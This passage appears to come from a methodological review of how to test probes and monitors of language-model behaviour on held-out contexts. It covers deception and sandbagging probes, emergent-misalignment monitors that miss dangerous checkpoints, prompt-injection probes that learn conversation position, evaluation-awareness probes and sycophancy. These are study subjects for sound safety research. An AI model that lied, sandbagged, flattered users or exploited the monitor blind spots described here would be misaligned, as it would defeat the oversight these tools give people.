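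The researchers then tried to choose components without any data from the new datasets. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the top rating in both of two runs had an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. That recovers 78% of the possible gain on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help, as one would expect if that probe had learned mainly the quirks of its training data.

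### New types of scenario

Yu and colleagues held out a different kind of context, the type of event in a short story. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on a building without knowing that people are inside, but the platoon leader and the soldier know. The probes recover intention and foresight, as well as whether the person acted voluntarily, could have prevented the harm and had a duty to do so.

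The eight-fold design prevents two kinds of data leakage. Each fold withholds a scenario type in every role where it occurs, and the researchers trained separate probes for Chinese and English, so a translation of a test story could not appear in the training data.

In the larger models, the probes' accuracy approaches 90% for intention and duty but is lower for foresight. Guessing would give 50%. However, these figures pool the template stories with the Reddit stories, which the researchers split into random folds, so they don't show how well the probes work on a new type of scenario. At most layers of the three larger models, the probes beat a classifier that used only the words of the story.

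These probes detect facts about a story rather than the model's behaviour. To connect the two, Yu and colleagues shifted the activations along each probe's direction and checked whether the model's ratings of responsibility and blame moved as psychological theory predicts. They tested five models, five facts and two kinds of rating, using questions outside the probe's training folds. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of the 50 combinations passed, compared with only six at 20%. A fact that a probe can detect at some layer therefore does not necessarily influence the answer from that layer.

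### New agent software

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that manages its tools, memory and retries. Changing the scaffold can change how often the same model fails a task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict its score on the whole benchmark, using data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. A regression fitted to earlier agents' results predicts the full score from the selected tasks, which are chosen in each fold without using the test agents' data.

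Ndzomga compares five ways of dividing the agents. The table gives averages over benchmarks, with the best method of selecting tasks for each benchmark.

| Test agents | Rank correlation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with training on the same scaffold only | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One agent, with training on all scaffolds | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new agent in order of submission | 0.90 | 0.71 |
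| All agents on one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

When a scaffold is held out, the forecasts still rank the agents almost as well but predict their scores much less accurately. On a web navigation benchmark, the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 while R-squared was negative. The forecasts are therefore reliable enough for choosing between two agents on a new scaffold, but not for estimating how often an agent will fail. Picking the best selection method afterwards also makes the results look slightly better. Averaged over all the methods, the scores for a new scaffold are 0.87 and 0.50.

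Surprisingly, the random split has the lowest R-squared, probably because its test sets are small. Seven of the eight benchmarks have only 13 to 38 agents, so a random fifth contains three to eight. If those few agents happen to have similar scores, even modest errors make R-squared very low. The random split's low R-squared therefore does not mean that familiar scaffolds are harder to predict than new ones.

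The seven smaller benchmarks also have only two scaffolds each, so withholding one leaves a single scaffold to learn from. On one of them, nearly every agent used the same scaffold, so the test was impossible. The best evidence about new scaffolds comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks and 101 agents on 23 scaffolds. Ndzomga's preferred method, which keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, had a rank correlation of 0.984 there for withheld scaffolds.

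Testing agents in order of submission resembles how a leaderboard grows. Terminal-Bench started with 50 agents and gained 51 over the next three and a half months, on 17 new types of scaffold. But the first agent on a new scaffold joins the training data for the next agent, so this split mixes new scaffolds with ones that recently entered the training data.

In all five designs, the predictor also has the new agent's results on the selected tasks, which make up perhaps half the benchmark. So although the scaffold is new to the regression, these scores don't measure how well it would forecast an agent that nobody has run, which would be much harder.

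### Before and after adaptation

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) reports scores both before and after its predictor trains on the new context. The predictor is a copy of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, fine-tuned to read one of the original model's chains of reasoning and forecast what that model would do in further runs. It forecasts how often the model would give the same answer again (consistency) and how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt (sensitivity). The researchers measured sensitivity by deleting the parts one by one.

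Each predictor was trained on two of three datasets and tested on the third, first without further training and then after at most about 600 steps of training on that dataset. The scores are rank correlations.

| Withheld dataset | Sensitivity, direct | Sensitivity, adapted | Consistency, direct | Consistency, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
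| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| TreeCut (mathematics problems) | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

Only the direct scores come from a leave-one-context-out test. They show useful transfer for sensitivity and very little for consistency. The ranking for consistency on RuleTaker was no better than chance, but the ordinary correlation was 0.238, so the forecasts weren't wholly uninformative. The adapted scores instead measure how well the method works for someone who can collect labels in the new context. Those labels take a lot of computation, because each requires running the model ten times on a prompt, and for sensitivity ten more times on every shortened version.

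Direct transfer worked better when the held-out context was more similar to the training data. When the researchers trained on the other parts of FEVEROUS and withheld only claims about numbers, the correlations were 0.565 for sensitivity and 0.311 for consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 read the same reasoning without any training for the task and reached 0.463 and 0.173, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.322 and 0.223. The comparison with the table is only rough, because the numerical claims are a different test from the whole of FEVEROUS.

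A rise after adaptation doesn't show how much the earlier training contributed, since the further training might have worked equally well from scratch. Levy and colleagues compared the two starting points for a related behaviour. They trained predictors to forecast whether the model would have answered differently without a hint in the prompt, and tested them on wordings of the hint not used in training. A predictor that had first learned sensitivity reached a rank correlation of 0.800, and one that started from the original language model reached 0.732. The ordinary correlations were almost equal, at 0.817 and 0.814. The earlier training seems to have improved the ranking a little but hardly changed the rest of the fit.

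### When one dataset holds most of the dangerous cases

A leave-one-context-out score can also be lower than the score on entirely new datasets. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that detects emergent misalignment during training. At regular points, called checkpoints, the monitor measures how far the model's average activation has moved along seven directions, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, uses these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if that share is above 6%.

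The researchers fitted a separate monitor for each of four language models, using four datasets: insecure code, a mixture with a few harmful requests, bad medical advice and ordinary school mathematics. Leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on dangerous and safe checkpoints) of 71.7% and an AUROC of 0.889. Training on all four datasets and testing on three others gave 98.1% and 0.989.

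Most of the errors in the first test came from a few folds. When the medical advice dataset was withheld, the monitors missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. Nghiem and colleagues' counts show that, without the medical advice, the training data for Qwen and Gemma contained no dangerous checkpoints. A random forest's forecast is an average of outcomes in its training data, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If no training checkpoint is above 6%, the monitor cannot raise an alarm, regardless of the activations.

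The three new datasets were an easier test. One contains risky financial advice and another contains subtly wrong professional advice, and both closely resemble the medical advice in the training data. The third, a set of number sequences, never made these models dangerous. The 98.1% therefore mostly measures transfer from one kind of bad advice to another.

To find out how much that relationship mattered, the researchers regrouped the datasets and withheld all three kinds of advice together. They also added a dataset of reckless suggestions about extreme sports to the training data.

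| Training data | Dangerous checkpoints missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except advice | 7.6% | 0.978 |
| The same, without extreme sports | 68.0% | 0.674 |

When the training data included extreme sports, the monitors worked nearly as well as before. When it was left out, the monitors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint, while the one for Mistral missed only 1.9%. The remaining training data contained 65 dangerous checkpoints for Mistral, three for Llama, and none for Qwen or Gemma. Dangerous training examples seem to matter at least as much as examples on the right subject.

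The conclusion still depends on how the datasets are grouped. Suggestions about extreme sports are arguably advice too, and someone who grouped them with advice would report the 68.0% as the result for a new category. That figure would mostly reflect the missing dangerous examples. A fairer test would need training data with many dangerous checkpoints from datasets that contain no recommendations of any kind, and so far such checkpoints exist only for Mistral.

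### How much the behaviour itself changes

A new context may change how common a behaviour is, as well as whether a predictor still works. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this change in frequency in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using ten descriptions of personal conflicts based on Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if another language model found no hint in it that the user was at fault. That model agreed with human annotators in 81.5% of cases.

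Five models answered the same questions with no context, after two weeks of a participant's real chatbot conversations, and with a memory profile that summarised those conversations. The conversations came from 38 participants. The changes are in percentage points and come from a regression that also accounts for participants' gender and political views.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change after real conversations | Change with memory profile |
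|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini was the least sycophantic model without context, but with memory profiles its rate would be roughly 75%, well above GPT 5.1's. A forecast based on tests without context would get both the rate and the order of these two models wrong. No single correction for memory profiles would help, because their effect depends on the model. Some of the change doesn't require information about the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations raised the rate by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini.

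*LLMs Contain Multitudes* measures how context affects a model's choice between two options, such as which of two countries has cooler people. Models made the choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. On Llama 3.3 70B, switching between two of these contexts changed the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the amount of randomness in the model's output. Testing a predictor on paraphrases is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in a new context.

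The same researchers had models rank 50 outcomes, from receiving money to a nuclear war. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, so a predictor that copied the ranking from another context would appear very accurate. This high correlation comes largely from easy comparisons, such as saving a life against owing money. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Among outcomes about saving human lives, the average correlation was 0.88, and in the worst pair of contexts it was 0.71. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

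### Changed rates and changed signals

A change in how often a behaviour occurs and a change in the signals that predict it have different effects on a probe, and need different remedies. Let π be the rate of the behaviour in the training context and π′ the rate in the new one. Suppose that the probe's scores for sycophantic replies have the same distribution in both contexts, and that the same is true of its scores for candid replies. Then the AUROC doesn't change, and neither does the share of sycophantic replies that it catches at a fixed threshold. Only its probabilities are wrong, and they can be corrected with one number:

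$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here p is the probability from a well-calibrated probe in the old context and p′ is the right probability in the new one. If the rate rises from 30% to 75%, as it roughly would for Gemini with memory profiles, the last factor is 3 / 0.43, or about 7, and a probability of 0.50 should become 0.88. The correction requires only an estimate of the new rate, which can come from a modest random sample of labelled replies.

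A change in the signals is more serious than a change in how often the behaviour occurs. von Klinski and colleagues' two tests with characters isolate it well, because both contain the same answers, half true and half false, and differ only in the system prompt before the true answers. The "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 between the two tests, and this can't come from a change in how often the model lies. Correcting the probabilities for a new rate would not repair it, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the correction doesn't change.

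In an intermediate case, the scores of all the records shift or stretch but mostly keep their order. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitors on models trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and then applied them to models in which training had changed every weight. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold the monitors missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. Resetting the threshold may be enough, as with some of Fomin's withheld datasets.

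However, resetting the threshold does not always work. When Nghiem and colleagues started from models that were already misaligned, the monitors failed to detect them, and recalibration did not restore a comparable balance between missed cases and false alarms. The monitors measure movement away from the starting point, and these models had become misaligned before measurement began.

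## When a good held-out score does not support the claim

A score on withheld groups supports a claim about new groups only if the withheld groups did not influence the predictor and differ from the training data in the way that future cases will. Either condition can fail even when the training data contains no withheld records.

### Settings chosen by their held-out score

Suppose a team tries a probe on 20 layers in a test with six withheld contexts, and all 20 layers are equally good, with a true average AUROC of 0.70. Each measured average has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normal, the best of the 20 layers will score about 0.76. If the team picks the best layer separately for each context, the average of those six best scores will be about 0.84, because one context's score is noisier than an average over six. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the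 inflation would be smaller in practice.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this inflation for probes on models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on test data instead of validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because of how the researchers had chosen it.

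Researchers may also be tempted to choose the settings of malicious-prompt probes by their held-out scores. Fomin kept the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B because it was the conventional choice, although layer 27 was slightly more accurate on withheld datasets (82.3% against 81.8%). The token at which the probe reads the activations mattered far more. Accuracy at the end of the user's message was 43% on one dataset of harmful requests and 71% on one of email attacks, while just before the model's reply it was 65% and 29%. The first position averages 57% and the second 47%. Picking the better position for each dataset would give 68%, which no single probe achieved. Bajwa and Poesio avoid the problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation within the training data.

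Researchers in domain generalisation encountered this problem earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven image datasets, withholding one domain at a time. The paper used three methods to choose each algorithm's settings from 20 candidates. The table shows percentage accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label varies by domain. IRM is an algorithm that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain.

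| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation records from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain, withheld in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Validation records from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has a large advantage only in the last row, which uses what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection. A researcher who tuned IRM this way but tuned the baseline properly would report a gain of 18 points, although there is no gain when both are tuned properly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain.

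Some papers still report oracle results. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports them alongside results from a valid method and warns that they may be optimistic. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that the leakage shrinks when several test domains have to share one choice of settings, as the example with 20 layers suggests.

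The second row of the table shows a different problem. Withholding whole domains during tuning gave worse settings than using an ordinary validation set. Over all seven datasets, ordinary training averaged 63.8% when tuned on withheld domains and 67.0% when tuned on an ordinary validation set. Most of that difference comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the averages are 68.7% and 69.5%. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested the question with more safeguards, designing a selection rule on two image datasets and freezing it before applying it to two others with 14 test domains. The rule keeps the 16 of 64 configurations that do best on ordinary validation data, then picks the one with the highest and steadiest accuracy on withheld training domains.

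Compared with ordinary validation alone, the frozen rule gained 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960, and it did worse on nine of the 14 domains. Yet in all 14 cases it had chosen a configuration that scored better on the withheld training domains. So nested tuning with whole groups withheld may not find better settings, even though it prevents tuning from inflating the outer score.

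Information about the test groups can also influence a probe through the prompt used to generate its training data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), a language model writes the training conversations, and one version of its instructions describes every kind of conversation in the test data. This reasonably represents a developer who knows what traffic to expect, but it does not test the probe on unforeseen contexts. Design choices based on earlier papers can introduce the same problem. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses layer 15 because it had the best AUROC across domains in previous research. If that research used the same test datasets, they influenced the choice of layer.

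### Artefacts common to every fold

Withholding groups can't expose a cue that all the groups share, as happened with the truth probes that failed on negated statements. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports such a cue in tests of monitors that look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other content an AI agent reads. The data come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications, including a bank and a travel service. In the standard evaluation, the positive cases are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative cases are other moments in the same attacked runs.

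Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Trained on two applications and tested on the other two, it had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96, not far below the probes. In every application, injections in this benchmark arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer.

The researchers removed the cue by comparing each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. In new applications, the standard probes flagged a median of 70% of the clean twins. They also flagged 94% of harmless notices laid out like an attack. Adding both kinds of harmless case to the training data cut these false alarms to 6% and 10%.

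The corrected probes had a weakness that the standard evaluation did not reveal. They caught 96% of attacks written as plain text in familiar applications but only 58% in new ones. Part of this drop comes from the threshold, since in new applications the corrected probes ranked such attacks above the clean twins better than the standard probes did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

A held-out score can also be high because the datasets share a template. Several researchers have trained probes to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, and some reported that the probes transfer to withheld datasets. Because benchmarks tend to look alike, such probes may be detecting format instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B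 classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on both test and real-use prompts, each with and without the benchmark format, reduced this to 7.2%.

However, that second figure comes from a random split of four sources. All the informal test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection. The problem may also depend on model size, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that context matters more, and format less, in larger models.

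Using a single judge is a third possible source of a misleading held-out score. Suppose one language model labels the replies in every context and tends to label short ones sycophantic. A probe that detects length will then do well in every fold. Having people relabel a sample from each context would reveal the error, but withholding more contexts would not.

### Groups drawn too finely, or redrawn

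Fomin merged Gandalf, a set of 114 prompts that try to extract a password, with the much larger Mosscap because the two datasets share a system prompt. If they had stayed separate groups, the Gandalf fold would have been close to a random split.

Giving scenario families separate labels does not keep a test held out if the training data change to include what the test was meant to withhold. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to cancel planned actions when the reasons for them fail, and tested that model directly, with no separate predictor. Some actions have a second, independent justification and should go ahead. Abouzahra withheld the families of scenarios built around these backups from training, and the model wrongly cancelled 26 of 34 such actions. When Abouzahra then added backups to scenarios in the training families, the errors fell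 to 0 or 1.

The training data still contained no examples from the withheld families, but it did contain the idea that defined them, so Abouzahra warns against treating the result as an untouched test. Neither set of training data included another withheld rule, which forbids carrying out certain actions together in full. On that rule, every fine-tuned version did worse than two larger models without that fine-tuning.

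Redrawing the groups after seeing the results is a form of selection. Suppose a team can reasonably group its datasets by topic, format or author, and that all three groupings have the same expected AUROC, with independent errors of 0.04. Reporting the best of the three raises the reported AUROC by about 0.03 on average.

Zaveri had a similar reason to revise a rule after seeing its results. The frozen rule won five times and lost three when it picked a configuration ranked second to eighth on ordinary validation, but lost all six times when it picked one ranked ninth to sixteenth. Zaveri points out that limiting the rule to the top eight, which looks like the obvious improvement, would require new datasets to test it, because the confirmation results would have shaped the new rule.

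### One part withheld, two parts new

A predictor that works on new contexts and new behaviours in separate tests may still fail when both are new. Fomin criticises an earlier probe for a similar gap in its testing, because its developers withheld types of attack but trained and tested within the same datasets.

In the example with six behaviours and six contexts, a team that tested only new contexts and made the broader claim would report an error of 14.5 points instead of 26.0. Running both tests doesn't solve this, since the larger of the two errors is not an upper limit. For the additive predictor there is a useful approximation, in which $e^2$ is the expected squared error:

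$$e^2_{\text{both}} \approx e^2_{\text{behaviour}} + e^2_{\text{context}} - e^2_{\text{neither}}$$

Here the rule gives 570 + 210 − 108 = 672, or 25.9 points. A probe may not follow it, because a change of context can alter the signal that carried over between behaviours.

Robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, varied the tone, typing noise and structure of prompts and measured how much eleven language models changed their responses. No model was uniformly stable, and switching datasets could reverse the models' ranking, although with only 16 prompts per dataset some reversals may be due to chance.

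### Deployment that resembles none of the groups

Leaving out each group in turn tests only the kinds of difference that exist between the groups. In *Latent Undertow*, the best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.918 on withheld datasets, against 0.998 on familiar ones. Those scores are for clean text, and the paper's main finding is that ordinary typos break the probes. A developer who had checked all 29 folds would still not have known about this problem.

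An update to the language model is another such difference. Suppose positive and negative cases lie two standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If further training rotates the signal's direction by 60 degrees, the separation along the old direction halves and the AUROC falls to 0.76. Cross-validation could not have detected this drop, because every fold used activations from the old version.

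*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) acknowledges that it did not test a probe trained on one version of a model on a later version. Predictors that don't read activations can also fail on a later version, because an update can change the behaviour itself, as fine-tuning did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. A team with records from several versions can treat each version as a group, train the predictor on earlier versions and test it on the next.

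### Can withholding whole groups be too pessimistic?

All the failures so far make a predictor look better than it is. The opposite criticism is that withholding whole groups tests a predictor on a harder task than it will face, so researchers reject predictors that would have worked. Ecologists have argued about this for years when making maps, where they measure something, such as the mass of a forest, in some places and train a predictor to fill in the rest.

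Places close together tend to be similar, so a random split leaves near neighbours of the test points in the training data. Roberts and colleagues (2017) criticised random splits for this reason and recommended withholding whole blocks of the map. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, cite a study of central African forests in which R-squared ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the validation method.

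Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* with an experiment on a complete map of forest biomass, which they treated as the truth. The map covered a 928 by 1,642 kilometre part of the Amazon basin. They drew 500 locations, trained a predictor on them and compared each validation method's estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the locations.

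When the locations were random or evenly spaced, random folds were nearly unbiased. When the locations were clustered, random folds underestimated the error. The two spatial methods overestimated it in every case, and the one that removes training data within 350 kilometres of each test point did so severely. For a test point in the middle of the region, that removes the data from a quarter of the map, although in use nearly every place on a well-sampled map has a training point nearby.

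Wadoux and colleagues' main argument, which does not depend on these numbers, is that the test points have to represent the places where people will use the map. They do not have to be far from the training points or unrelated to them. The sure way to get representative test points is a probability sample, in which every place has a known chance of selection. The estimated error is then unbiased however close the test points are to the training points. Withholding blocks does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of block size.

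Later work has narrowed the disagreement. Some of the same researchers returned to the difficult case of clustered samples in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, several groups have now found in simulations that random folds overestimate accuracy for clustered samples, and that spatial folds underestimate it unless the clustering is strong. Linnenbrink and colleagues favour a third method, which builds folds so that test points are about as far from the training points as the prediction locations are.

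They repeated the Amazon experiment with additional sampling designs, and this method gave reliable estimates in all but one. The exception was prediction for an entirely new region, where even the matched folds and the spatial blocks underestimated the error.

For language models, too, the test should resemble the use. To test a monitor on its current traffic, a company can label a random sample of that traffic and keep it out of training. Held-out scores can also be too pessimistic for language models, as they were for the monitors of emergent misalignment, where the new datasets mostly resembled the training data.

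The remedies used for maps work less well for language model behaviour. Researchers can draw a probability sample from a map because it has a border and a complete list of places. Nobody has a complete list of behaviours, and a probability sample cannot include a behaviour that has not yet appeared. There is also no agreed measure of the distance between behaviours such as lying and sandbagging, as there is between places. Finally, attackers look for contexts in which a monitor fails, a problem that forest mapping does not have.

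The ecologists' warning about overly pessimistic estimates therefore applies best to known behaviours in traffic that a company can sample. A new kind of misconduct is more like the unsampled region, where withholding whole blocks still gave estimates that were too optimistic.

### Which split can support which claim

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, states the general rule that a split must withhold the factors named in the claim. New trials in the same kitchen, with the same objects and camera, do not show whether a robot will work in other kitchens. The claim also depends on what data the predictor may use from the new setting. For example, Kale and Vishwanath set one of their thresholds so that it flags 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs. This requires no attack examples, but it requires some traffic from that application, so the result does not apply when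 the application is first used.

The table gives the least demanding test that could support each claim. Passing it is necessary but not sufficient.

| Claim: the predictor works on | Least demanding test |
|---|---|
| New records of known behaviours in known contexts | Random split of records |
| A company's current traffic | Random sample of that traffic, kept out of training |
| A known behaviour in a new context | Leave-one-context-out |
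| A new context with a few labelled records | Leave-one-context-out, with the same number of labels from the test context |
| A new behaviour in a known context | Leave-one-behaviour-out |
| A behaviour unrelated to any in training | Withhold whole families of behaviours |
| A new behaviour in a new context | Withhold one of each together |
| The next version of a language model | Train on earlier versions and test on a later one |
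| The behaviour itself, not an artefact of the data | A suitable split, plus matched cases that differ only in the behaviour |
| Conditions unlike any in the data | New data; no split of the old data is enough |

For a reader to check a claim against this table, "10-fold cross-validation" is too little information, as Baygin and colleagues point out. A paper should report:

- what defines a group, which groups the researchers merged or split, and whether they did so before seeing any results;
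- every choice that used results from withheld groups, including layers, thresholds and prompts, and how many options they tried;
- what the predictor receives from a new group, such as unlabelled traffic, a few labels or other models' results;
- the number of groups, the score for each one and the method of combining them, since a handful of groups leaves wide uncertainty;
- the score of a baseline that cannot detect the behaviour, such as one that uses only text length and position;
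- the version of the language model, and any generator, template or judge that all the groups share.
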